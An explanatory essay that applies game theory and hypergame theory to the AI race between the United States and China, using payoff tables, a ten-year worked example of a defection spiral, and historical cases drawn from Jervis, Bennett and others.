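# Hypergames in AI competition: rivals who see different payoff structures

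## The two games and the three ways rivals can disagree about them

The United States and China lead the world in advanced AI, and each has to decide how fast to develop it. In the simplest version of this decision, a country can either race, developing AI as fast as possible, or restrain, holding back on condition that its rival does the same. The outcome of either choice depends on what the other country does, so this is a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on one another.

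The prize is usually called either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. Most definitions of AGI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) roughly agree that it is AI that matches people at most cognitive work and does it with some autonomy. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) defines superintelligence as AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

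Analysts dispute which game the two countries are in. Some describe a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. Others describe a stag hunt, where restraint is better as long as the other side also holds back. The two governments may also disagree about this, and a model in which each player has its own view of the game is called a hypergame.

### The payoffs

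Game theorists use four letters for a country's payoffs: R if both countries restrain, T if it alone races, P if both race, and S if it alone restrains. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's. The numbers rank each country's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) and don't show how much better one outcome is than the next.

Stag hunt (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 1):

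| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Prisoner's dilemma (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 1):

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A player's best reply is the action that gives it the highest payoff against a particular action by the other player. In the prisoner's dilemma, if B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. Racing is A's best reply in both cases, so it is a dominant action, meaning one that is best whatever the other player does. B's payoffs mirror A's, so B races too. Each gets 2, when mutual restraint would have given each 3.

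The stag hunt has no dominant action, because each player does best by matching the other. If B restrains, A gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions where neither player gains by changing its action alone. The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both players race. The stag hunt has two, one in which both race and one in which both restrain themselves, and both players prefer mutual restraint. Two countries in a stag hunt can still get stuck in a race, but if they reach mutual restraint, neither has a reason to leave it.

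The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can bring down a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can run off after a rabbit. The political scientist Robert Jervis applied it to armaments in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He ranked mutual disarmament first, being armed while others are disarmed second, an arms race third, and being disarmed while others are armed last.

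The payoff order is T > R > P > S in the prisoner's dilemma and R > T > P > S in the stag hunt, which also allows T and P to tie. Only the top two payoffs swap places. In both games a country prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, and would rather race than be the only one holding back. So a government that fears an arms race, and fears falling behind even more, could be in either game. The difference is whether it would still want to race against a rival it knew to be holding back. According to Jervis, a country in a prisoner's dilemma has both offensive and defensive reasons to race, while in a stag hunt it has only defensive ones.

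Planners can easily leave out the comparison that determines which game they are in. Jervis reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer considered what would follow if only Britain built (T), if only Russia built (S) and if both built (P), and he favoured building. He never considered the case in which neither built (R), so readers could not work out from the memorandum which game Britain was in.

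### Three situations under one description

Someone who remarks that one rival sees a stag hunt and the other a prisoner's dilemma could mean any of the following about the side that is inclined to race:

(a) It correctly believes that its payoff from racing against a restrained rival (T) is higher than its payoff from mutual restraint (R).

(b) It prefers mutual restraint, but believes that the rival wants to race.

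(c) It is wrong about its own payoffs, for example about what winning would bring.

All three can produce exactly the same behaviour, and they need different remedies.

The first case is a government that really prefers to race. The argument for racing in a prisoner's dilemma requires only that a player know its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out. Reassuring this government about its rival would not help, because it would race even against a rival it trusted completely. Better knowledge of the technology would not help either, since by assumption the government already has its payoffs right. The payoffs themselves have to change, for example through a penalty that takes T below R, or through repeated dealings over a long period in which racing today leads the other side to abandon restraint later.

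One player with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs is enough to prevent mutual restraint. Suppose A has the stag-hunt payoffs, B has the prisoner's-dilemma payoffs, and each knows the other's. B races because racing is its dominant strategy. Because A knows B's payoffs, it expects B to race, and its best reply is to race too. Both get 2, although mutual restraint would have given A its best outcome and B its second best.

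In the next case, B also has stag-hunt payoffs, but A still believes that B has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. A's perceived game, meaning the game as A believes it to be, is the same as before, so A races for the same reason. A reasons correctly but is wrong about B's attributed preferences, meaning what A believes B wants. If B makes the same mistake about A, they both race and get an outcome worth 2 apiece, when both wanted the one worth 4. The psychologist Scott Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, argued from survey data that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union fitted a pattern of this kind, which he called a perceptual dilemma, better than it fitted a prisoner's dilemma.

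This is the case that information about the rival can resolve, even if the information is imperfect. If we treat the numbers in the stag-hunt table as amounts, and let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain, then restraining is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) to A on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraining is better when p is above one half. Katzke and Futerman use the same reasoning to argue that verification of an agreement on superintelligence could be far from perfect and still work, because a state never needs to be certain.

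Learning more about a rival doesn't always help. If the rival does prefer to race, the information confirms the fear, and even a rival that prefers restraint may still race. Jervis asks why a hunter would expect a companion to abandon his own first choice. The companion may not understand the situation, may be unable to control himself when a rabbit runs past, or may be worried about somebody else in the party. Voicing these doubts makes things worse, because the others then have more reason to expect the speaker to chase the rabbit. So for A to hold back, it has to believe that B prefers restraint, that B's leaders can stick to it, and that B expects restraint from A. B's actions are poor evidence of any of this because of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe.

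### Being wrong about one's own payoffs

Case (c) is the least familiar in ordinary game theory, which normally assumes that players know what they stand to gain. It may be the most important case for AI, because the payoffs depend on how the technology will behave at a level of ability that nobody has experience with yet.

A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, has a simple model in which a country's estimate of the chance of catastrophe can determine which game it is in. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes and everybody gets 0. Whoever builds it either wins, or loses control of it and brings catastrophe on both sides. Suppose winning is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth −9. A country that races alone and puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent expects a payoff of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5. That beats 0, so T is above R and the country is in a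 prisoner's dilemma. If it puts the chance at 20 percent, it expects 0.80 − 1.80, or −1, and is in a stag hunt. The game changes at 10 percent. Two advisers with the same values and the same view of the rival could recommend opposite policies toward a restrained rival if their estimates fell on different sides of that threshold.

The value of winning matters as much as the danger. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would give its owner only limited power to coerce a country with nuclear weapons, since that country could always respond by raising the risk of nuclear war. If he is right, governments that expect dominance from AGI have set T too high. Halving the value of winning in the example above lowers the switch from 10 percent to a little over 5. Katzke and Futerman also question this payoff. They grant, for the sake of argument,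 that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but argue that anything so powerful would also endanger its owner, because rivals might go to war to stop the project, its builders might lose control of it, and the few people in command might escape every check on their power at home.

Neither argument proves that the racing side is mistaken. If superintelligence turns out to be easy to control and its owner can dictate terms to everyone else, then the government that saw a stag hunt was wrong about its own payoffs. Information about the technology can correct the mistake in case (c), but nobody knows in advance which side will turn out to be wrong.

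An error about one's own payoffs can also do damage without changing the game. Jervis observes that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. His example is the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. The two sides disagreed about S, the payoff for holding back alone. In the stag-hunt table, if a government thinks S is −2 when it is really 1, the game is still a stag hunt, but the government must put the chance that its rival will hold back at four fifths, rather than one half, before it will hold back too.

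The cases can also combine, so that correcting the error in one leaves a government in another. Suppose research convinces a government that superintelligence is more dangerous than it had thought. It has corrected its own payoffs and now prefers mutual restraint. But if it doubts that its rival has read the same research and drawn the same conclusion, it has moved from case (c) to case (b) and keeps racing. Each side needs to know that the other knows about the danger. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Their model changes from a prisoner's dilemma into a game with two equilibria once the perceived risk outweighs the gain from being first, but they add that the two countries would still need ways to establish common knowledge and check each other's commitments.

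They also assume that both countries hold the same view of the risks and benefits, and leave differing perceptions for later work. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) write that decisions depend on how players perceive the cost of losing control, but they give that cost a single objective value and also leave differing beliefs to future research. This is a reasonable way to start, but it rules out cases (b) and (c).

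### What evidence could separate them

An observer can learn little about a country's motives from the fact that it is racing, because a country that wants supremacy and a frightened country that would gladly stop both race. The two behave differently when they are confident that their rival is holding back, because a country that was only afraid would then hold back too. Such moments are rare, and most of the available evidence is indirect.

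Historical cases offer the best chance of comparing what leaders believed about a rival with what the rival wanted, since archives sometimes open on both sides. But they involve other weapons and other governments, and provide little evidence about what winning an AI race would bring. Surveys can ask people to rank the four outcomes for their own side and then for the other, which measures preferences and attributed preferences separately. However, researchers can't always survey the people whose preferences matter. Plous had data from the United States Senate but had to use stand-ins for the Soviet elite.

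In an experiment the researcher sets the payoffs, so a subject who races in a stag hunt cannot be doing it because T is higher than R. Experiments are therefore good for testing what changes a belief. Plous (1987), in a second paper titled *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, compared a strategy of matching the other player with one that began with unconditional cooperation and then matched. A government with its survival at stake may not respond as a laboratory subject does. Formal models show which conclusions follow from which payoffs and beliefs, but not which payoffs and beliefs real governments have.

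The remaining evidence is the two governments' record of spending, rules, official statements and talks. It is the only evidence about the actual rivals, but it is also what they have most reason to manage. A country shows its rival much more by giving up a lead it could have kept than by publicly calling for restraint when the other side is sure to refuse, since such a call risks little.

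## Hypergame theory, with a worked AI example

An ordinary payoff table cannot represent disagreement about the payoffs. Game theorists usually assume that the table is common knowledge, meaning that all the players see the same table, all know this, all know that the others know it, and so on without end. In 1977 the operational researcher Peter Bennett proposed a theory that drops this assumption and coined the word hypergame for it. Kovach, Gibson and Lamont (2015) describe in *Hypergame Theory* how a player may think its opponent's decision irrational when the opponent is choosing sensibly in the different game it believes it is playing.

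### What a hypergame contains

Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, define a hypergame as

H = (N, {G_i}),

where N is the set of players and G_i is the game as player i perceives it. Each perceived game has three parts of its own:

G_i = (N_i, A_i, R_i).

N_i is the set of players that i believes are involved. A_i contains the actions that i believes each of them can take. R_i contains i's own ranking of the outcomes and the rankings that i believes the other players have. For two countries A and B, the hypergame is the pair G_A and G_B. In the basic version of the theory, only an outside analyst can see both games and compare them.

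The theory uses rankings because an analyst can often tell which of two outcomes a government prefers without being able to put a number on the difference.

A player can be wrong about any of the three parts. It may misread the other side's preferences, overlook something the other side can do, or miss a player. For example, a government that considers only one rival state has the wrong set of players if a company can also decide on its own to race.

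If the players are wrong only about each other's preferences, an analyst can also write down the game they would be in without those mistakes. Sasaki and Kijima call this the base game in *Preservation of Misperceptions*. To build it, the analyst takes A's ranking from A's perceived game and B's ranking from B's. This works only if each player knows its own preferences, so it suits a government that is wrong about its rival but not one that is wrong about what superintelligence would bring it.

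### Who knows that the views differ

Analysts sort hypergames into levels by how much the players know about each other's views. In a first-level hypergame, the players see different games, but each assumes that everyone is playing the game it sees. In a second-level hypergame, at least one player knows that the views differ, so it must consider two tables, its own and the one it thinks the other player is using. In a third-level hypergame, a player also has a view of what the other player thinks it thinks. In *HYPANT*, a thesis on software for analysing hypergames, Brumley (2003) counts the tables needed as pⁿ for p players at level n, so a two-player hypergame needs 2, 4 and 8 tables at the first, second and third levels.

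Brumley describes a case that needs three levels. In 1944 the Allies could land at Normandy or Calais, and in the model the Germans could defend only one. The Germans believed that Calais was the real target and Normandy a feint. They also believed that the Allies thought the feint had worked and therefore expected to find Calais undefended. That is a German belief about an Allied belief about a German belief. The Allies had worked to create it, for instance by letting the Germans find out that the Allies were buying maps of the Calais region. Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at the third level on the grounds that people seldom reason more deeply.

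### Equilibrium when there is more than one table

A Nash equilibrium is defined for a single payoff table, so we need another way to predict what players will do in a hypergame. Sasaki and Kijima use two definitions for this.

In a hyper Nash equilibrium, each player chooses an action that belongs to some Nash equilibrium of the game it perceives. Hyper Nash equilibria are the outcomes that could happen in one round. Some of them will surprise the players, because A's action may come from an equilibrium that doesn't exist in B's table.

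A stable hyper Nash equilibrium is an outcome that is a Nash equilibrium in every player's perceived game, so each player sees the other do what it expected. Trencsenyi and colleagues use the term "hypergame Nash equilibrium" only for this stricter kind, which can confuse readers of both papers.

An outcome can be stable even if no player sees the game correctly. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (Bakker, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) points out that players have no motive to revise their views as long as each does what the other expects, even if those views differ or are false. Giving the players more layers of beliefs about each other's beliefs would not necessarily change that.

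Sasaki and Kijima prove, however, that every stable outcome is also a Nash equilibrium of the base game, which limits the outcomes a mistake can sustain. In a stable outcome, each player makes its best reply according to its own ranking. Those two rankings make up the base game, so neither player would gain by moving alone there. Two countries that both have stag-hunt preferences can therefore stay in a mutual race by mistake, because a mutual race is already an equilibrium of the stag hunt, but a mistake can't keep one of them racing year after year while the other holds back.

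### A and B over ten years

Suppose countries A and B each decide every year whether to keep their largest training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, below a set limit. We call staying below the limit restraint and going above it racing. They decide at the same time, and each learns at the end of the year what the other did.

Both countries have the stag-hunt preferences from the previous section. A believes this and thinks B does too, but B believes that A has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma.

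A's perceived game is then the stag-hunt table, which is also the base game. B's perceived game looks like this, with A's payoff first:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In B's table, racing is A's dominant action, so B expects A to race and races too. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium in that table. A's table is a stag hunt with two equilibria, mutual racing and mutual restraint. Both countries prefer mutual restraint, so suppose A restrains in the hope of reaching it. A more cautious A could have raced from the start, since mutual racing is also an equilibrium.

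In year one, A restrains and B races. A gets 1 when it expected 4, and B gets 3 when it expected 2. This is a hyper Nash equilibrium but not a stable one, because neither player expected these payoffs.

A now has to work out why B raced. B may prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, in which case it exploited A. Or B may want mutual restraint but have doubted that A would hold back. If A expects B to keep racing, its best reply is to race in either case, but it will think very differently of B depending on which explanation it believes. Suppose A decides that B set out to exploit it.

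This is an easy mistake to make, and at least one formal learning rule would lead A to it. Kovach and colleagues describe Gharesifard and Cortés's swap learning method, in which a player watches its opponent's moves and reorders the opponent's supposed preferences to fit them. A modified version assumes that the opponent has perfect information and is playing its best strategy. If A applies that assumption to year one, it must conclude that B ranks racing alone above mutual restraint. A then swaps the top two places in its model of B's ranking, which changes B's supposed preferences from those of a stag hunt to those of a prisoner's dilemma. The error comes from assuming that B had perfect information, when B raced because it had the wrong idea about A.

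In year two both countries race and get 2 each. A mutual race is now the only equilibrium in both perceived games, so each country keeps doing what the other expects, and nothing contradicts either one's beliefs. If the payoffs are amounts that can be added up, A collects 19 over ten years and B collects 21, while mutual restraint would have given each of them 40. Only B was mistaken at first, but by the end both countries are. This sequence is a defection spiral. B raced out of fear, which gave A a reason to race, and A's racing then looked to B like proof that B had been right about A all along.

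B had one chance to notice its error, because A held back in year one and a country with prisoner's-dilemma preferences would not have. Sasaki, Hämäläinen and Saarinen (2015) argue in *Modeling Systems of Holding Back as Hypergames* that such a surprise can make the mistaken side revise its view, but they give no rule for how it does so. B could just as well decide that A was short of chips that year or had hidden a training run. Once A races in year two, these explanations look more plausible.

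Taking the evidence seriously doesn't guarantee a good result either. Suppose B concludes from year one that A is trustworthy, and restrains in year two. But A has decided to race that year, so A gets 3 and B gets 1. Each country has again drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. If both keep responding to what the other did last, they can keep swapping roles indefinitely, with one racing while the other restrains. Each then averages 2 a year, the same as in a mutual race. According to Kovach and colleagues, Gharesifard and Cortés found a similar problem in general form. They showed that one player who tries unexpected actions can reduce its misperception and reach an outcome that is rational for it, but that play may end in a cycle if both players do this.

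### The same countries with different beliefs

Small changes in what A and B want or believe give the following results in year one. Here, "prefers to race" means having prisoner's dilemma preferences.

| Wants and beliefs | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both want mutual restraint, but B thinks A prefers to race | restrains | races | 1, 3 |
| Both want mutual restraint, but each thinks the other prefers to race | races | races | 2, 2 |
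| B prefers to race, but A thinks B wants mutual restraint | restrains | races | 1, 4 |
| Both want mutual restraint, B thinks A prefers to race, and A knows this | races | races | 2, 2 |
| Each knows the other wants mutual restraint, but B thinks A doesn't know this about B | restrains | races | 1, 3 |

When both countries misread each other, they race from the first year and neither is surprised. Plous called this pattern a perceptual dilemma. Sasaki and colleagues study the same structure under the name "systems of holding back". In their example, a Finnish couple would both like more romance. The husband doesn't buy roses because he thinks his wife has lost interest, and she makes no effort because she thinks the same of him. Their true preferences are the 4, 3, 2, 1 of the stag hunt, with romance in place of restraint. Each partner thinks the other likes an unromantic marriage best of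 all. This is a harsher misreading than the one in the A and B example, since a country in a prisoner's dilemma still prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race. The result is the same because it is enough for each side to believe that the other will hold back its affection, or race, no matter what.

Sasaki and colleagues compare a player's view of the game to a scientific hypothesis that no observation has refuted yet. The couple's hypotheses are false, but the couple never runs the experiment that would refute them. This makes a shared error harder to escape than a one-sided one. In the A and B example, A's restraint in year one at least gave B some evidence.

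The record is hardest to interpret when B really does prefer to race. A restrains, B races, and then both race for good, just as they did when B was only mistaken. The only difference is that B valued its year alone at 4 rather than 3, which A can't observe. From the same evidence, A would conclude that B meant to exploit it, correctly here but wrongly in the original example.

If A understands B's mistake, the outcome of a single round is only slightly better for A than before, and it is worse for B. The game is now a second-level hypergame, because A knows that B sees a table in which A always races. A therefore knows that B will race, and races too, since racing gives A 2 and restraining gives it 1. Understanding the mistake helps A more than this only if A can correct it before the two countries choose, or if there are later rounds in which a correction would benefit A.

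If there are later rounds, A can use restraint to try to change B's mind. Each year that A restrains while B races, A scores one point less than it would by racing. If B changes its mind and both then restrain, A gains two points in every year that follows. Sasaki and colleagues recommend a similar move to the husband, who should buy the roses without waiting to fully understand his wife's view. They admit that it fails if she really does prefer things as they are, because she will be a little surprised and carry on as before. Roses are also cheap, whereas a government may think that falling behind in AI for one year would set it back by far more than a point, or would settle the race and leave no later years to recover the loss.

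A may not be able to correct B's misperception simply by telling B what it wants. In *Hypergame Analysis Of Mediation Mechanisms For Correction Of Misperceptions*, Sawada and Kijima (2003) examined a two-player hypergame in which one player misreads the other and both would gain from clearing this up. In their model, talking directly did not correct the misperception, but talking through a mediator could. One possible reason in our example is that A wants B to restrain whether A has stag-hunt or prisoner's-dilemma preferences. In the prisoner's-dilemma case, that is how A would get its payoff of 4. Either type of A would therefore assure B of its good intentions, so B can't use the assurance to work out which type it faces. To help, a mediator needs a way of learning each side's view that the sides themselves lack, and B has to trust the mediator.

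In the last row of the table, each country is right about the other's preferences. B knows that A wants mutual restraint, but B thinks that A believes B prefers to race, and that A will therefore race in self-defence. So B races. A does not hold that belief, so it restrains. More information about A's aims would not help B, which needs information about A's opinion of B. If A then finds out about B's worry, the hypergame reaches the third level. A can predict that B will race, and in a single round A will race too, even though each country knows what the other wants.

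### Fear of being outguessed

A country may also race because it doesn't trust its own reading of the rival. Russell Vane, who developed a second form of the theory around 2000, built this worry into the calculation. In his version one player lists the different ways in which its opponent might see the game and gives each a weight. It then works out the average payoff of each of its own options, and finally marks that average down according to how much it fears that the opponent has seen through it. Kovach and colleagues give the formula as

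HEU = EU − (EU − G) × g.

HEU stands for hypergame expected utility. EU is an option's expected, or average, payoff, G is its worst-case payoff, and g is the probability the player assigns to being outguessed.

Suppose A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that B will restrain. Treating the stag-hunt numbers as amounts, restraining is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 to A on average, with a worst case of 1. Racing is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8, with a worst case of 2. With no fear of being outguessed (g = 0), A restrains. As g rises, the value of restraint falls by 2.4g and the value of racing by only 0.8g, so the two are equal at g = 0.375. Above that, A races, even though it still thinks B will probably restrain and still prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome.

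The formula partly counts the same danger twice, since the average already includes the 20 percent chance that B races. It makes sense only if g stands for something extra, such as A's suspicion that B has deceived it about the 80 percent. That suspicion is reasonable when B has a motive to look harmless.

### When one side sees a different danger

All the examples so far assume that a country would rather race than fall behind. Someone who thinks a mutual race would probably end in catastrophe may prefer to fall behind. *Hypergames and Bayesian Games* (Sasaki and Kijima, 2012) uses an example in which one player believes the game is a prisoner's dilemma and the other believes it is chicken. In chicken, the worst outcome for each player is the one where neither gives way.

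Suppose A's payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma and B's are those of chicken. A races, because racing is always better in its table. B's table has two equilibria, each with one country racing and the other restraining. If B restrains, A gets its best outcome and B its third best. If B races because it expects A to back down, A races too, which gives A its third-best outcome and B its worst. B would be better off knowing A's true preferences, since it would then restrain and avoid the mutual race, but the two countries still would not reach mutual restraint.

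The same paper shows that an analyst can rewrite any basic hypergame as a Bayesian game, in which players assign probabilities to each other's possible preferences. A and B would then each assign a probability of 1 to a single possibility. Bennett disliked the Bayesian approach because, as Brumley reports, he thought real players don't use probabilities to work out an opponent's preferences.

### France, football and the missile crisis

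Bennett and Malcolm Dando were the first to apply hypergame theory to a real conflict, in a 1979 model of the fall of France in 1940. In Brumley's summary of their account, the French believed that Germany could attack either at the fortified Maginot Line in the south or through Belgium in the north. They planned to intercept a northern attack, or to bring troops down from the north if Germany attacked the Maginot Line. Bennett and Dando could find no fault with this plan for the game the French thought they were playing. But Germany had a third option, an attack through the Ardennes, which the French had dismissed as infeasible. Brumley treats the case as a second-level hypergame because only the Germans knew that the French were missing an option.

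France's error differs from B's because France had not misjudged what Germany wanted. The difference matters for AI because the two errors need largely different remedies. Reassurance and talks can correct a mistaken view of a rival's aims, but they don't help a government that has never thought of one of the ways its rival could get ahead.

Bennett and others' 1980 study of football hooliganism is much closer to the A and B example. Its players are the fans and the authorities at British matches in the late 1970s, and the researchers used empirical studies to decide which games each side might think it was playing. According to Kovach and colleagues, the result depended on how fans interpreted the authorities' preparations, how the authorities interpreted fans who were "playing hooligan", and how much earlier incidents affected expectations of the next match. After trouble at one match,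 the authorities were pressed to take tougher measures at the next. Fans who were treated as dangerous might start to act that way. Over several rounds, each side could come to see the other as increasingly malevolent. The researchers recommended tolerance, so that the authorities would stop over-preparing and the memory of earlier incidents would gradually have less influence.

That advice is easier to follow at a football ground than between nuclear powers, because authorities who are too tolerant one Saturday can bring more police the next. The study still shows that a defection spiral can develop without malice or sophisticated reasoning, and that outside pressure can drive it. The authorities had to appear firm, whatever they privately thought of the fans.

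Bennett and Dando (1982), in *The arms race as a hypergame*, then turned to the nuclear competition of their own time. They set out several simple models, each based on different perceptions that might explain the two sides' behaviour. They took seriously the possibility that each side was arming mainly out of genuine fear of the other, and asked why such a cycle of distrust should be so hard to break. They looked for an answer in how governments define the problem, and argued that many bad decisions come from competent analysis of the wrong question.

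The argument fits B's position well. B's analysts could spend ten years studying how to respond to a rival that prefers to race, and correctly conclude every time that B should race, without anyone asking whether A does prefer to race. The 1903 railway memorandum that Jervis reprinted has a related fault, as it carefully compares three outcomes but leaves out the fourth. Bennett and Dando's route towards a safer world therefore starts with how each side frames its choice, which comes before any proposal for arms control. That is a sensible place to start, but it can't show that the fear was mutual. If one of the superpowers had been seeking an advantage for its own sake, the models built on fear would have been just as tidy and would have led to bad advice.

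The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 became a standard test case. *Hypergame theory in two-person conflicts with application to the Cuban missile conflicts* (1990) models it as a series of two-person hypergames of different levels to show what misperception adds to the analysis. Brumley used the crisis to test his software, then ran two more versions with altered preference rankings. In a study from the 1980s, Fraser and others compared five methods of analysis on a hypothetical nuclear confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union and judged hypergame analysis the best for real conflicts. This is weak evidence in its favour, because Fraser had helped to develop hypergame analysis and a hypothetical confrontation has no true outcome to check the methods against.

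### What the analyst has to supply

Most hypergame models of real conflicts describe events that were already over. Trencsenyi and colleagues note that Bennett's theory began as a tool for analysing conflicts after the fact, and that its early applications were all retrospective or hypothetical. Hindsight helps because archives and memoirs reveal what each side believed, but it also lets the analyst choose perceived games that lead to the known result. Kovach and colleagues say that a 1985 model of a water dispute at Lake Biwa in Japan correctly identified the compromise that had settled it. The dispute dated from the early 1970s, and the result would be more impressive if the model had come before the settlement. Analysts have also tried to model ongoing conflicts. In about 1980, the staff of a British shipping company invited Bennett and his colleagues to model a crisis then under way in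 their industry.

The analyst also has to supply the preferences, and the conclusions can depend on a single choice. If someone modelling A and B swaps the top two entries in B's ranking, a misunderstanding becomes a justified suspicion. The model still reproduces every recorded move, so the mathematics can't be used to decide between the two interpretations. An analyst who already thinks a rival is aggressive, or frightened, can easily build a hypergame that supports that view.

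In work with Huxham that Brumley cites, Bennett partly defended simple models, arguing that the builder of a drastically simplified model has to decide openly what to include and how the parts connect. This is a fair point about models used in debate. Two officials who disagree about China or the United States could each fill in the rival's ranking and see exactly where they differ, though they would still need evidence to settle the disagreement.

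The theory also doesn't explain where mistaken beliefs come from. Sasaki and colleagues list this as an open question, asking why the husband decided that his wife had lost interest. They also leave open how a player should revise its view after a surprise, especially if the truth is something it had never thought of. Both gaps affect the A and B example. Its ending depends on A drawing a hostile conclusion from year one and B drawing none, but the theory permits other reactions.

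Recent hypergame research has moved away from international conflict. For their survey, Trencsenyi and colleagues began with 380 search results and found 123 works that made real use of hypergames. They excluded 74 of these, mostly because the hypergame was used only for outside analysis and not to guide the players. That left 49 studies. The survey's six fields did not include diplomacy or arms control. Cybersecurity was the most active field, since defenders of computer networks often want an attacker to see the wrong game. A few of the studies used language models as players.

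Of those 49 studies, 15 were practical, meaning they tested a usable system in a realistic setting. Nine of the 15 used a simplified form of the theory, such as perceived games without the full hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. This simplification may matter little in engineering, but it could matter a good deal when analyzing a race between two governments. A model without the hierarchy cannot represent a country that correctly understands its rival's wishes but races anyway because it misjudges what the rival thinks of it.

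## Historical studies: Jervis's two models and cases that fit each

Hypergame theory describes what happens once rivals see different games, but it doesn't explain how they came to see them differently. Robert Jervis worked on that question for decades. Part of his answer is that the position states are in can make peaceful governments frighten each other, even when nobody reasons badly. The rest is about how leaders habitually interpret evidence.

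### The security dilemma

No world government protects states from one another, so each has to look after its own safety. Jervis observes in his 1978 article that a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only criminals. Most of the things that would protect a state, however, could also hurt its neighbours. Between the world wars, the British politician Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure, and he may well have meant it. But Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid another country's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies.

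This is the security dilemma, and it doesn't require a mistake. Japan could have believed MacDonald completely and still worried, because his successors would inherit the ships and he couldn't bind them. Rousseau's hunters did not have this problem, nor did they need to control distant territory, whereas states often believe they must. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every few years he found a new region that Britain had to guard because it protected the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept getting further from India.

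Jervis uses the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma to work out what would ease the problem. He can treat them similarly because an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, like a stag hunt, gives each state a reason to hold back as long as the other does. In both games, mutual restraint becomes more likely if R or S rises, T or P falls, or each side grows more confident that the other will hold back.

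Jervis thinks S, the payoff for holding back alone, matters most. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to chase the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before choosing. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of upheavals on the Continent because it was an island with a stable government. Austria had strong powers all around it and felt it had to interfere in its neighbours' affairs early.

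The stag-hunt table from the first section shows how large this effect can be. With S at 1, A needs to believe there is at least an even chance that B will restrain before it restrains itself. If S rises to 1.75, so that being left behind is only slightly worse than a mutual race, A can restrain when it puts that chance at just over one in five. The threshold falls because A loses less if B races, even though neither country has become more trustworthy.

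### Attack, defence and telling them apart

The severity of the dilemma depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage, which can affect both spending and timing. Suppose each side treats any addition to the other's forces as a possible threat, and 50 cents of defence cancels a dollar of attack. If A spends an extra $100 million, B needs $50 million to feel as safe as before, A then needs $25 million, and the race dies out. If cancelling a dollar of attack takes $1.50, B needs $150 million, A then needs $225 million, and the race keeps growing.

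Timing matters when striking first would bring a large advantage. European governments before 1914 had watched Bismarck win wars quickly and with fairly small losses, and they expected attackers to go on winning. They therefore recruited allies in advance, reacted sharply to each other's military budgets and felt strong pressure to move first once war seemed likely. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. Jervis notes that nobody held the same belief about fleets, because everyone knew what mines, submarines and coastal guns could do to an attacker. In August 1914 the armies attacked while the navies prepared to defend themselves. Because the same governments faced the same crisis on land and at sea, this is unusually good evidence that beliefs about attack and defence affect behaviour, and it shows that those beliefs can do damage even when they are false.

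The other condition is whether a state can arm for defence in a way that looks different from arming for attack. If it can, peaceful states can recognise each other, and an aggressor gives warning when it starts to buy the wrong weapons. Jervis combines the two conditions to get four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look alike | The most dangerous: states can protect themselves only by threatening others | The dilemma remains, but states can be fairly safe without alarming others much |
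| Offensive and defensive arms look different | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression can still pay | The safest |

Governments have sometimes tried to move into a safer part of this table. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. As a result, the Japanese could not defeat the American fleet far from Japan, and the Americans had no strong bases from which to attack Japan. Such agreements have been rare. At the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga remarked that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end you are looking at. The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that some weapons clearly fall on one side or the other, even if the line between offensive and defensive is blurred.

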